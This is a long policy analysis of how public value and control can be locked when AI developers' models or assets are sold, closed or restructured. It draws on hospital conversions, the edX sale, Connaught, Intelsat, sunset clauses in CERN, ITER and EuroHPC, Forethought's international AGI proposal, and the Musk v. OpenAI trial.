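A public-interest bidder may not always have to make the highest offer. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) invited "higher or otherwise better offers", which leaves room for terms other than price. Judge Walsh also counted TTAM's privacy promises and the continuity of the service in its favour. A buyer that regulators trust can save creditors the cost of a long dispute. 23andMe estimated that a slower route to the same sale, through a reorganisation plan, would cost at least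 $20 million. Creditors facing such a costly delay might reasonably accept a slightly lower bid from a nonprofit, though they would be unlikely to accept one $100 million lower.

Time could be a bigger obstacle than price for a government. Character.AI's auction was held 50 days after the company filed, and bidders had only 20 days between the court's approval of the auction rules and the deadline for bids. A public agency that needed new money from a legislature could hardly have met that deadline. At the rate the company was losing money, waiting another two months would have cost it $16 million to $18 million, or about two-thirds of the winning cash bid. A government that wanted to buy a failing developer's models would need money and legal authority in place beforehand.

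Many governments could afford $24.7 million for a smaller developer's models, although they would also have to pay to run them. A licence like Disney's would let a public body use the technology without taking over the business. But a non-exclusive licence leaves the owner free to sell the model to others, so it would not help a government whose main aim was to keep a dangerous system out of private hands.

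## What happened when assets built for the public were sold to private buyers?

Most nonprofits that sell to private buyers are still solvent when they sell, so their boards have time to compare offers and attach conditions, and most of the price can go to a public purpose instead of to creditors. The largest body of evidence on what happens after these sales comes from American hospitals and health insurers, hundreds of which have changed hands or become for-profit companies since the 1980s.

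### Hospitals and health insurers

When a private buyer acquires a nonprofit hospital, federal law and most state laws require the money from the sale to serve charitable purposes similar to those of the original nonprofit (Treanor and Dann, 2017, *Update from the Field*). The money usually endows a conversion foundation, a charity that invests it and makes grants.

A health insurer can also convert by selling its own shares to the public instead of finding a buyer. Colorado's Blue Cross plan considered treating its policyholders as the beneficiaries but rejected the idea as impractical. It planned instead to give all the proceeds of the share sale to a new foundation, according to *Who's minding the store?* (1998).

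The largest payment came from Blue Cross of California. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold some of WellPoint's shares to investors. At first it argued that it owed nothing to charity because the nonprofit parent still existed. Regulators disagreed, and in 1996 two new foundations received $3.2 billion. As at OpenAI in 2025, regulators could secure a large payment because the nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary that held the business.

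| Date of count | Conversion foundations | Assets |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1997 | More than 80 | More than $9 billion |
| November 2015 | 242 | $16.3 billion at the 104 that answered a survey |
| 2021 | 303 | Almost $40 billion, from 2018 tax filings |

The 2021 figures come from Grantmakers In Health's *Update from the Field*, a census by an association of health funders. The census also includes sales between nonprofits, so not all of this money came from private buyers. The median foundation held $54 million. The largest, the California Endowment, held $3.8 billion and was one of the two foundations that Blue Cross of California had funded.

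It is harder to establish whether the charities got a fair price. Frank McLoughlin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Community Catalyst, argued in 1998 that the $9 billion should have been higher because many regulators had been "asleep at the wheel" before 1995, but he did not estimate the shortfall. *The Role of Healthcare Conversion Foundations in Investing in Population Health* (Balio, Galler and Meit, 2024) reviews research from the 1990s that called for more formal oversight so that communities would not lose resources.

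The concern was reasonable, since 155 hospitals and hospital systems converted between 1994 and 1996, when few states had specific rules for such sales. A board that negotiates with one buyer can check the price only against an expert's estimate. Colorado's method largely avoids this problem because the foundation receives whatever investors pay. However, the shares may still rise soon after the sale.

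Nebraska passed a law in 1996 that let the state veto a hospital sale before it closed. Previously, the attorney general might have stepped in only after the sale. Two proposed sales had prompted the law, and both hospitals turned down their buyers after going through the state's review.

### What the foundations did, and what happened to care

Balio and colleagues studied 51 foundations that came from hospital sales. In 2021 these foundations gave away $382 million. Between 2011 and 2021 their grants averaged about $20 a year for each resident of the areas they served, and about $33 where those areas included rural or other non-metropolitan counties. The researchers concluded that these grants were similar in scale to what tax-exempt hospitals spend on community benefits, though both vary widely.

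The foundations gave out about 4.1% of their assets in grants each year. US law requires private foundations to distribute at least 5%, but some administrative costs count towards that figure. These foundations therefore seem to have kept the money in charitable use and spent it at a normal rate. But the study covered only private foundations. About half of all conversion foundations are public charities, which have no minimum payout, and a few are social welfare organisations, which don't have to spend any of their endowment on charity.

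Similar spending also pays for different things. Nonprofit hospitals spend much of their community benefit on free care, while the foundations more often support disease prevention, housing and other influences on health. A housing grant does little for an uninsured patient who needs surgery. In Treanor and Dann's survey, 87% of foundations reported no continuing financial relationship with the organisation that produced their money.

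Evidence is mixed on whether patients fared worse after hospitals became for-profit. The economists Picone, Chou and Sloan found in 2002 that patient deaths rose in the first year or two after conversion, while profits rose and staffing fell. In 2014 the health researchers Joynt, Orav and Jha compared 237 hospitals that had converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that had not. The converted hospitals' finances improved more, but they found no difference in death rates or in how many poor patients the hospitals treated.

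The economist Leemore Dafny found in 2019 that Blue Cross health insurers raised premiums after converting to for-profit status in markets where they had a large share, and that their competitors did too. So the effect of a sale may depend on how much competition the buyer faces. This is worrying for AI, because only a few companies develop the leading models.

The health sales show that a lock on value can work for decades, but they are a poor guide to what would happen to technology. A town that sells its hospital usually still has a hospital, the new owner needs a licence to run it, and the foundation can pay for similar care elsewhere. The buyer of an AI model could copy it or move it abroad, which nobody can do with a hospital. The health sales also provide little evidence about assets that become dangerous in the wrong hands.

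### Why Harvard and MIT sold edX

edX is a closer comparison because its main assets were software, contracts, user data and a brand. Harvard and MIT launched it in 2012 as a nonprofit that offered free online university courses, and gave it $40 million each. In June 2021, edX agreed to sell nearly all its assets for $800 million to 2U, a listed company that ran online degree programmes for universities.

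The sellers said edX could no longer compete. It lost $17.4 million in its 2020 financial year on revenue of $84.7 million, according to Harvard Magazine's *edX Exit* (2021). Its commercial rival Coursera had just raised more than half a billion dollars by listing its shares. The edX board considered alternatives with an investment adviser but judged them worse for learners and universities, according to MIT News' *FAQs on agreement to sell edX to 2U, Inc*. A nonprofit AI developer could make the same argument more forcefully, because training a leading model costs far more than running a course website.

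2U wanted edX's 39 million users because it hoped enough of them would move on to its paid degrees to cut its marketing costs per enrolment by 10% to 15%. Critics said this was turning edX into a "lead generator", and MIT's dean of digital learning resigned in protest, Times Higher Education reported.

### What the edX sale locked

edX transferred its assets to a new subsidiary, and 2U then bought the subsidiary, as 2U's *Entry into a Material Definitive Agreement* (2021) describes. The sale closed on 16 November 2021 after the Massachusetts attorney general and the state's highest court had approved it, according to Schmidt (2021), in *Close of the edX/2U transaction*.

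The lock on value worked well. edX's *Notes to Unaudited Financial Statements* put the price at about $773 million, slightly below the headline figure. Harvard and MIT got back the $30 million they had recently lent edX but not the $80 million they had given it, because charity law required the rest of the proceeds to be used for edX's purposes. That money stayed with the original nonprofit, which later took the name Axim Collaborative.

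The sellers also locked one asset. MIT News' *MIT and Harvard agree to transfer edX to ed-tech firm 2U* explains that the sale excluded Open edX, the open-source software that ran edX and more than 2,000 other learning sites. The nonprofit kept the software and licensed it to 2U. An AI charity could similarly sell its app and customer contracts but keep its model weights, provided that the licence did not let the buyer copy the weights and use them as it liked.

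The sale separated the software from the business, but each side still used names that the other owned. Under 2U's *Membership Interest Purchase Agreement* (2021), the nonprofit owned the software but licensed the edX and Open edX names from the company that 2U bought. The nonprofit kept the names of two groups of courses, MicroMasters and MicroBachelors, and licensed them to 2U.

The website, the edX brand, the user base and the universities' contracts all went to 2U. So did most of the staff. For these parts of the business, the sellers relied on a set of promises that lasted five years. Among other things, 2U agreed to:

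- keep a free track that let learners follow every course without earning a certificate;
- honour edX's existing agreements with universities;
- protect learners' data and professors' rights in their courses;
- host every course that a member university chose to put on the platform.

### How strong were 2U's promises?

In some ways the contract was stricter than OpenAI's agreement with California. Every year, 2U had to report on its compliance, publish a version of the report, and have its chief executive meet the nonprofit's board to answer questions. A company that bought edX or 2U could take over the agreement only if it accepted the same terms, so 2U could not legitimately escape its promises by selling. If 2U broke a promise, the nonprofit could ask a court to order it to comply, and 2U agreed in advance not to argue that paying damages would be enough.

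Only the nonprofit could use these rights. Learners and professors had no rights under the agreement, even though its promises mainly protected them. The nonprofit also had to tell 2U about a breach within six months of learning of it, or lose the claim. 2U then had 45 days to respond. After that, a joint committee would discuss the dispute, and then 2U's chief executive and the nonprofit's board would. These steps could take nearly three months, and the parties then had to attempt mediation before either could ask for a court order. This process would be far too slow if a buyer were misusing an AI model, though it might be acceptable for a dispute over course prices.

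2U's promise on corporate form was weaker. It had to make reasonable efforts to hold edX in a public benefit company or something similar. It also had to set up a board committee to consider whether 2U itself should become such a company, but 2U could decide not to.

Outsiders could not easily check whether 2U kept its promises. 2U's first annual report, *Our Mission Commitments* (2023), said that most courses were free or low-cost and that the company had launched more than 500 free courses in 2022. The sellers had described a free track for every course, which is a stronger commitment than "most". The difference does not prove a breach, because the public copy of the contract omits the schedule containing the exact promises. An asset lock that relies on public pressure would need that wording to be published.

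### edX after 2U's bankruptcy

2U borrowed $475 million to help pay for edX. The expected savings on marketing never appeared and enrolments fell, according to Class Central's *Harvard and MIT's $800 Million Mistake* (2024). Investors had valued 2U at $5 billion in 2018, but by May 2024 its shares were worth less than $35 million in total. It filed for bankruptcy that July with debts of nearly $950 million, according to The Harvard Crimson's *3 Years Ago, 2U Purchased edX From Harvard and MIT* (2024). Under a deal with its creditors, 2U would cut its debts by more than half and receive about $110 million in new money.

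2U's bankruptcy put its promises to edX's nonprofit at risk, because with the court's permission a bankrupt US company can abandon many contracts under which both sides still have duties, leaving the other side with a claim for money. Public accounts of the case do not show how the court treated these promises. On EdTech's *2U layoffs and other observations* reports that 2U kept both edX and its university partners. 2U also went on offering free courses, and an anonymous overview by Schema Knowledgebase, with prices from February 2025, still lists free access for most courses.

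Two circumstances probably helped the free courses survive. The creditors restructured 2U's debts instead of selling edX separately, so no new owner tried to acquire the website without the promises. The free courses also attracted customers for 2U's paid programmes, which gave the company a commercial reason to keep them. Their survival is therefore only weak evidence that the contract worked. If free access had become expensive for 2U, the nonprofit might have had to defend it in the bankruptcy court.

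The business around the free courses changed more. Class Central found in 2024 that most of the programmes on edX's homepage had come from 2U. 2U had also put the edX name on its boot camps, short intensive training courses that British inspectors had criticised. Users could still take a free course, but on a website now run for a different purpose. The promises covered what edX had to keep offering much more thoroughly than what 2U could do with the edX name.

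The five years ended on 16 November 2026. 2U no longer needs the nonprofit's agreement to drop the free track, and a future buyer of edX would not inherit a duty to keep it. A final compliance report is due by mid-January 2027. It is too early to know whether 2U will use this freedom. The company was cutting jobs in 2026, though it told On EdTech that edX remained central to its business. edX's founding chief executive, Anant Agarwal, moved to an advisory role that summer. He wrote in *A New Chapter in a Lifelong Mission* (Agarwal, 2026) that edX had reached more than 100 million people.

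### Was the sale a mistake?

The sale was very good for the nonprofit's finances, and in hindsight edX's board chose nearly the best time to sell. Axim still held $735 million in June 2023, according to Class Central, while the company that had paid it was heading for bankruptcy.

Axim has been slower to turn the money into public benefit. Its expenses in that financial year were about $9 million, or 1.2% of its assets, well below the rate at which the hospital foundations make grants. Class Central concluded that Axim had achieved little for its wealth. Axim had not yet fully started work that year, however, and The Harvard Crimson reported that it had since funded 15 partnerships with universities.

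Régis Behmo, who sits on Open edX's technical oversight committee, defended Axim in a comment on Class Central's article, writing that it was putting substantial time and money into the software. He said the project had a clearer direction now that edX no longer dictated its plans, but that 2U's layoffs had left the project with fewer engineers. The nonprofit had kept the code, but many of its maintainers had gone to the buyer. A charity that kept its model weights but not its researchers would face the same problem, and probably sooner, because models become outdated faster than course software.

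The sale also shows that a sale under a lock on value is not always irreversible. By May 2024 Axim had far more money than 2U's shares were worth, although a buyer of the whole company would also have taken on its debts. Axim might have been able to buy back edX alone, but the purchase agreement has no section giving it the right to do so. That right could have been valuable to the public when 2U was weakest.

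### Connaught Laboratories

Connaught Laboratories started in 1914, when the physician John FitzGerald began making diphtheria antitoxin at the University of Toronto so that Canadians would not depend on expensive imports. It became a major producer of vaccines and insulin and used sales income to pay for research. By the early 1970s it needed investment that the university was reluctant to provide.

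In 1972 the university sold Connaught to the Canada Development Corporation, an investment company that the federal government had recently created to build up Canadian-owned businesses. The university used the proceeds, about C$29 million, to endow the Connaught Fund, which still pays for research, so Connaught's value at the time of the sale stayed in public use. The choice of buyer also seemed to protect the laboratories, since they would remain in Canadian hands under a company that the government largely owned.

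That protection ended when the government sold its shares during the 1980s. In 1989 the French vaccine maker Institut Mérieux bought Connaught for about C$942 million. The laboratories now belong to the French drug company Sanofi.

The difference between the two prices does not prove that the university sold too cheaply, because Connaught had grown, partly by buying other businesses, and there had been 17 years of inflation. But the university had sold its whole interest for a fixed sum, so the later growth went to others. If it had kept a quarter of the company, as OpenAI's foundation did, it would have shared in that growth but still would not have controlled who bought the laboratories.

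The vaccine plant stayed in Toronto, which counts in favour of the sale. But when Canada wanted more domestic vaccine production after the Covid-19 pandemic began, it had to negotiate with a private owner. In 2021 the federal and Ontario governments agreed to contribute up to about C$470 million towards a new influenza vaccine plant on Sanofi's Toronto site. A right to priority supplies in an emergency, binding on every later owner, might have protected the public better than selling first to a public buyer.

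The university had handled insulin differently. In the 1920s the inventors named on the patent assigned their rights to the university for a token dollar each. The university then licensed drug companies to make insulin, provided they met its quality standards. This allowed it to use private manufacturers while keeping the rights to the invention, at least until the patents expired.

### Britain's National Research Development Corporation

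Britain set up the National Research Development Corporation in 1949 to patent and license inventions from publicly funded research. Many people in Britain believed that American companies had profited from penicillin, a British discovery, because nobody in Britain had patented ways of making it. The law that created the corporation directed it to develop inventions from public research where the public interest required. The corporation also had first claim on many inventions from government-funded university research.

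Britain's National Research Development Corporation helped finance the hovercraft and earned large royalties from cephalosporins, a group of antibiotics. But in the 1970s it failed to patent monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that later became the basis of many important drugs, because it could not see an immediate use for them. A public body that receives an AI system could also misjudge what it has.

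In 1981 the government merged the corporation with another state body to form the British Technology Group. In 1985 it ended the group's first claim on university inventions, and universities began to license more of their own. Ministers saw licensing as a commercial business that would have more freedom in the private sector. In 1992 they sold the group for about £28 million to its managers and staff, several universities and financial investors.

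This sale had a much weaker asset lock than the sales of edX and Connaught. The government kept the proceeds and did not use them to endow a research fund, and the company that bought the patents did not take on the public corporation's duty to serve the public interest. That duty came from the law governing the corporation and was not a condition attached to the patents, so it did not pass to the buyer.

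The contracts with inventors lasted better. Universities had usually handed over their inventions for a share of the royalties, and the private company still had to pay that share. The company later shifted from licensing university inventions to making medical products. The American company Boston Scientific bought it in 2019 for about £3.3 billion. Most of that value came from businesses acquired since the privatisation, so the figure does not measure what Britain gave up in 1992.

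A government that pays for an AI model could include its right to use the model, or to approve a new owner, in each funding agreement and licence. That right would then be more likely to survive if the agency holding it were privatised.

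## How do sunset clauses work, and what happens when the time is up?

A sunset clause can apply to an organisation, a special power or a duty that comes with an asset. In each case, the drafter has to choose a trigger and decide what happens if nobody acts before the deadline.

### What can expire

The Gates Foundation's founders originally planned for it to close some decades after their deaths. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that it would instead close on 31 December 2045, after spending about $200 billion over 20 years. A board that can bring the closing date forward can presumably push it back too. A foundation can time its grants so that little money remains on the last day, but it could not spend down an AI model in this way and would need a recipient for it.

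A special power can expire while the organisation carries on. When Britain privatised the 12 regional electricity companies of England and Wales in 1990, the government kept a special share in each. A special share has little or no economic value but carries a veto or a similar right, and these stopped anyone from owning more than 15% of a company. They lapsed on 31 March 1995, leaving takeovers to ordinary company law. One bidder had made its offer more than three months earlier, and by the end of 1997 other companies had bought 11 of the 12. If a government's veto over the sale of an AI developer's models ran out in 2035, the government should expect buyers to start preparing well before then.

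Duties attached to an asset can also lapse while the asset and its owner survive. edX's five-year promises expired in November 2026, leaving its owner free to drop them. Duties can instead continue by default until somebody votes to end them. The governments behind Intelsat, the first global system of communications satellites, chose this arrangement when they handed the system to a private company.

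### Intelsat's interim agreement

In 1964 the United States, European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement to build and own communications satellites together. They reached it in only two years, partly because they postponed their disagreements, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

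The US started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. In return, it promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the body that coordinates radio frequencies. Both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for better terms if they waited.

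The interim agreement set a target date of January 1970 for a permanent replacement, but it stayed in force until there was one, so the satellites could keep operating during the negotiations. Talks began in February 1969, the parties settled the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The delay benefited the US, which kept its majority three years longer than planned.

The US kept its promise. The permanent agreement capped the US vote at 40%, made separate regional satellite systems easier to set up, and took management of Intelsat away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it.

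### Why the members gave up the satellites

Article V of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) made the treaty organisation the owner of the satellites. Each country named an investor, usually its state telephone company, whose financial interest depended on how much it used the system. The satellites therefore had a public purpose, but the investors also had a claim on their value.

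Intelsat had no closing date, and *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005) describes how competition ended its role instead. By 2000, Intelsat owned only 19 of the more than 200 commercial communications satellites in geostationary orbit. Undersea fibre-optic cables carried more American international calls than satellites did. Private rivals complained that Intelsat paid no taxes and that nobody could sue it.

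Intelsat's managers also wanted a change. They had to serve every country, charge all customers the same price for the same type of service, and consult more than 140 members before making big decisions, often in view of their competitors. They could not raise money on the stock market.

In 1999 the member states resolved to turn Intelsat into a private company. The US Congress added pressure in 2000 with a law that barred Intelsat from expanding its American services until it privatised, and threatened to shut it out of much of the US market if it missed the deadlines. On 18 July 2001 the treaty organisation transferred its satellites, and nearly everything else it owned or owed, to a new company that kept the Intelsat name. The assets were worth about $3 billion. In January 2005 a group of private investors bought the company for $5 billion, including $2 billion of debt.

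The members had not locked the value of the satellites. The national investors received the shares in the new company, and they still made up most of the shareholders who approved the 2005 sale. This was arguably fair, because they had paid for the system. But the arrangement left no endowment for communications in poor countries comparable to the health endowments that American hospital sales create. The public purpose depended entirely on the duties attached to the satellites.

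### The treaty body that stayed behind

The member states kept a small treaty organisation, now called ITSO, to police those duties. It has no satellites, and the American law barred it from owning shares in the company. Under a contract with ITSO, the company must keep every country connected, give all users fair access, and serve "lifeline" customers, mainly in poor countries or those with few alternatives.

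In 2000, 69 member countries qualified for lifeline protection because their average income was below $755 a year or they had fewer than three telephone lines per 100 people. Another 41 countries or territories qualified for some or all of their traffic because they had no affordable alternative. Their contracts generally fixed prices at pre-privatisation levels until at least 2013. Because market prices were falling, the fixed prices protected these customers poorly, and ITSO spent months negotiating a price index that would bring their prices closer to the market rate.

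ITSO had enough money for 12 years. After that, under Article XXI of its revised treaty, members could close it only by a two-thirds vote. If they kept it open, the company would have to pay ITSO's costs. Katkin predicted in 2005 that ITSO would survive, because the countries that relied on lifeline service had enough votes to save it, and because it cost little to run. It had four professional staff, who worked in the company's headquarters.

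He was right about the vote, since the members decided in 2012 to keep ITSO going, but funding turned out to be the weak point. ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) records that the company paid under agreements covering 2013 to 2019 and then refused to continue. ITSO started arbitration, but the company filed for bankruptcy in 2020, which suspended the case. ITSO then relied on short-term settlements. The company also stopped supplying some of the information it had agreed to provide, and ITSO could not tell whether the company had fully met its duties in 2025.

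Katkin had also predicted that the duties would survive a bankruptcy, and they did. He relied partly on the American rule against ending contracts merely because of a bankruptcy. That seems too optimistic, because the rule does not stop the bankrupt company from abandoning its contracts. His stronger argument was that any new owner would need approval from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had good reason to insist on the duties. When the Luxembourg satellite operator SES bought the company in July 2025, the FCC confirmed that the duties still applied. An AI developer's duties would probably be safer if its buyer also needed a licence to operate the model.

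SES has since agreed to fund ITSO until the end of its 2028 financial year. ITSO calls this a turning point and describes SES as much more cooperative than the previous owners, though this praise deserves some caution because SES funds ITSO. At the end of 2025, the two were still working out what information SES must supply.

ITSO's autumn 2026 assembly centred on the duties under SES, according to Télé Satellite et Numérique's *ITSO : la France défend la couverture satellitaire de l'outre-mer*. France was worried about the future of the satellite Intelsat 18 after December 2026. Belzamine, in *Télécommunications : la France défend le maintien de la couverture satellitaire mondiale*, calls the satellite essential to France's overseas territories. A company could presumably retire a satellite that one region relies on and still claim to provide global coverage.

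The member states did keep the orbital positions and radio frequencies that the satellites use, which the US and Britain license to the company. Since January 2017, an amendment to Article XII of the treaty has let other operators that accept the same duties use them if the company goes bankrupt or leaves them idle. This is the closest Intelsat's members came to locking the asset itself. A public AI project that sold its models could likewise keep something the buyer needed, such as the data centres. The protection would be weaker because the buyer could run the models elsewhere, whereas a satellite operator cannot copy an orbital position.

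### How CERN, ITER and EuroHPC would end

Three publicly funded science and computing projects have rules for their own closure. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in France, built by the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the US. EuroHPC buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries, including machines for training AI.

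| Project | When it ends | If nobody acts | Who gets the physical assets | Who gets the intellectual property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | When its members agree, or if fewer than five remain (Article XIV of its Convention) | It continues | The state where CERN has its seat handles the liquidation; members share any surplus in proportion to what they have paid in | Article XIV has no separate rule |
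| ITER | October 2042 (Article 24 of the ITER Agreement) | It ends | France takes the reactor and a fund for dismantling it (Article 16) | Licences that members already hold continue, under an annex |
| EuroHPC | 31 December 2033 (Article 1 of Regulation 2021/1173) | It ends | Members share any surplus in proportion to their financial contributions; supercomputers can go to the centres that host them or to another buyer (Article 11) | Researchers generally own the results of the work it funds |

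CERN's rule is easy to apply to cash. If the surplus were €1 billion, a country that had paid 20% of all the current members' contributions would receive €200 million, unless the members agreed otherwise. The rule works badly for an AI model, because 20% of a set of weights is useless. A liquidator could sell the model and divide the money, or give every member a full copy. CERN would have little reason to withhold a copy from anyone, since Article II of its Convention requires it to publish its results. But if the model were dangerous, distributing 20 or more copies across different countries would increase the risk of a leak.

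EuroHPC can transfer a supercomputer in kind to its host, which pays for the machine's remaining value. The regulation also permits a sale to another buyer.

ITER has the strictest arrangement of the three. Its main asset goes to a named government, together with money to look after it. The members pay into the dismantling fund in set shares, with 34% from the EU, 13% each from Japan and the US, and 10% from each of the others. They could agree on this fairly easily because a radioactive reactor at the end of its life is a burden that nobody was likely to fight over. An advanced AI model would also be a burden, but one worth competing for. Attaching a fund is still worth copying, since a public body that received the model's weights would have to pay for security from the first day.

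### Forethought's plan for an international AI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat model to AGI. The nine founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the largest training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Countries that didn't join but followed the rules would also receive a share of the profits. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as closer to work in progress and says the group does not currently plan to take it further.

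The proposal includes a draft treaty in plain English, which describes the arrangement as interim. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. The draft has no expiry date and no winding-up terms. It does not cover what happens if the members miss the deadline, or who would receive the models if the project closed.

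The members could still privatise the technology, as Intelsat's did. The project would own its models, and passing the intellectual property to private companies would need two-thirds of the votes. Votes depend on equity:

- The US would hold 52%.
- The other founding members would hold 15% between them.
- Countries that kept to the rules would receive 10%.
- Later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%.

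The founding members would together have 67%, just enough to approve a transfer. The US might not need the others, because companies can buy equity but cannot vote with it. If companies bought the whole 23%, and only the countries' shares counted, the US would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could by itself transfer the technology to an American company. Forethought's main proposal avoids this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty leaves that condition out, and anyone who develops the treaty further should restore it.

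The main proposal also has physical safeguards that the draft treaty lacks. The project would encrypt the weights, if this proves technically feasible, and divide them among the founding members, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of those members agreed. Every founding member's leadership would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the members fell out, these measures could stop one of them from leaving with a working model, which a treaty clause alone could not do. They could also make the model unusable for every member, which might be an acceptable default for a sufficiently dangerous system.

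A promise to renegotiate would probably not work as well for AGI as it did for satellites. In 1964 the US expected its dominance to decline, and it needed other countries to build or allow ground stations on their territory. Forethought acknowledges that the US may be less willing to make such a bargain if it expects its dominance to grow. A country that had gained a decisive lead through AGI would have little need for its partners and could let the new talks fail. If the interim terms stayed in force until the members replaced them, as Intelsat's did, that country would keep its majority indefinitely.

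### Should a public AI project have a time limit?

The best reason for a time limit is that the first AGI project might become too powerful to replace. Forethought argues, in a research note summarised in its overview, that such a project could in practice become a world government, so its governance should be explicitly interim. Governments rushing to set one up would also be locking in that year's balance of power. A deadline gives weaker members a chance to renegotiate the terms, and may persuade them to sign.

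The main danger is that the deadline arrives at a bad time, as may happen to ITER. Its agreement expires in October 2042 and normally reserves the last five years for shutting the reactor down. Under ITER's 2024 schedule, the reactor would start running on its full fusion fuel only in 2039, about two years after the shutdown phase is due to begin. The members can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but they must decide unanimously at least six years before it expires. Any of the seven members, including Russia and the US, could therefore block an extension or demand something in return.

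An AI project could have much less warning. A limit of five years after AGI might expire while the technology was still changing quickly and security mattered most. Staff might leave as the date approached, and a member that expected to gain from a break-up would have a reason to block renewal. If the project had debts, its creditors could press for a sale.

Setting one date to close the whole project therefore seems riskier than having separate rules for its powers and its assets. The US majority and the ban on rival training runs could expire on a fixed date unless a large majority of members renewed them, which they could do only a limited number of times. The project would keep the weights and its security duties until a qualified recipient had accepted them. Letting the ban lapse could restart a race between developers, so members would need to begin talks years before it expired, as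 ITER's must. They would also need to set aside money for whoever monitors the remaining duties, since ITSO's trouble began when it had to ask the company for its budget.

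## Who can enforce a lock, and how can it be undone?

Most people who would suffer if an AI charity sold its models to a reckless buyer could not sue to stop the sale. American law limits the right to sue, called standing, to a short list of people. The state attorney general is the only one on that list whose job includes policing charities in general.

### Who can sue

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, the state's Supreme Court let trustees of an osteopathic college sue too, partly because one office could not practically oversee every charity. The court still wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the public, but trustees were few and already responsible for the charity's affairs. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this history.

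The California Corporations Code also lets a charity's directors and officers sue. This helps when a director opposes a sale but does little when the whole board has approved it.

Donors can sometimes sue to enforce the terms of a gift. In a 2005 case, a court let a foundation do so after it had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, on terms that would move the gift to another medical school if the university did not meet the conditions. But a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, so a donor who wants to enforce a condition should put it in writing when making the gift.

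Users, neighbours and outside experts usually have no standing to sue unless they can show a special interest in the charity. Enforcement therefore depends mainly on the attorney general, whose office is often short of resources. An attorney general may also negotiate instead of suing, as California's and Delaware's did over OpenAI's restructuring. If an attorney general settles for too little, few others can challenge the result.

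### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to challenge OpenAI as a donor. He had given it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in a federal court in California. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and keep its technology open source.

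According to the court order, the founders had agreed that the foundation would own the technology and use it to benefit the world. That agreement would have locked the technology itself, but the founders did not include it in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which locked only the value of its assets.

OpenAI (2025) asked the court to reject the claim without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust to enforce. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in January 2026 that he did have standing, even though he had given much of the money through intermediaries. She left for trial the question of whether he had attached his two conditions.

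In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026), Musk asked the court to return the defendants' gains to the OpenAI charity, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and undo the restructuring. He sought no money for himself. His expert witness traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

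After a three-week trial, a nine-member jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims the same day. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

The jury answered only the question of timing on its verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). It did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it. The case therefore sets no precedent on whether a charity may move its AI technology into a company with private investors.

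Musk said he would appeal. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that in late May his lawyers were preparing the appeal. No ruling had been reported by early December. An appeal could be difficult because when Musk learned of the alleged breach is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

The case also shows the problem with relying on rich donors to enforce a lock. OpenAI's lawyers said Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, had sued to damage a competitor. Whatever his motives, few donors could afford a three-week trial against OpenAI and Microsoft, and those who could may well have business interests of their own.

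### Slow changes and the three-year limit

Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, starting when he discovered the breach or should have discovered it. His claim was too late if that date was before August 2021.

OpenAI had made most of the important changes by then. In 2019 it moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all its employees, to the for-profit business. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and another $2 billion in March 2021, each time gaining rights to use the technology commercially. Only Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023 clearly fell within the three years.

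Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until that investment. OpenAI replied that Altman had sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit business in August 2018. Musk had also written publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". But the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's assets, the change that mattered most for an asset lock.

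If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled the business and that investors' profits were capped. So when a developer changes gradually, its early steps can seem too small to justify a lawsuit, and by the time the full effect is clear, those steps may be too old to challenge.

There are good reasons for a time limit on lawsuits. Investors and employees need to know whether a company's structure is secure, and witnesses forget what they promised. The verdict also depended on what one well-informed donor knew, so a donor who had heard less might have had longer to sue.

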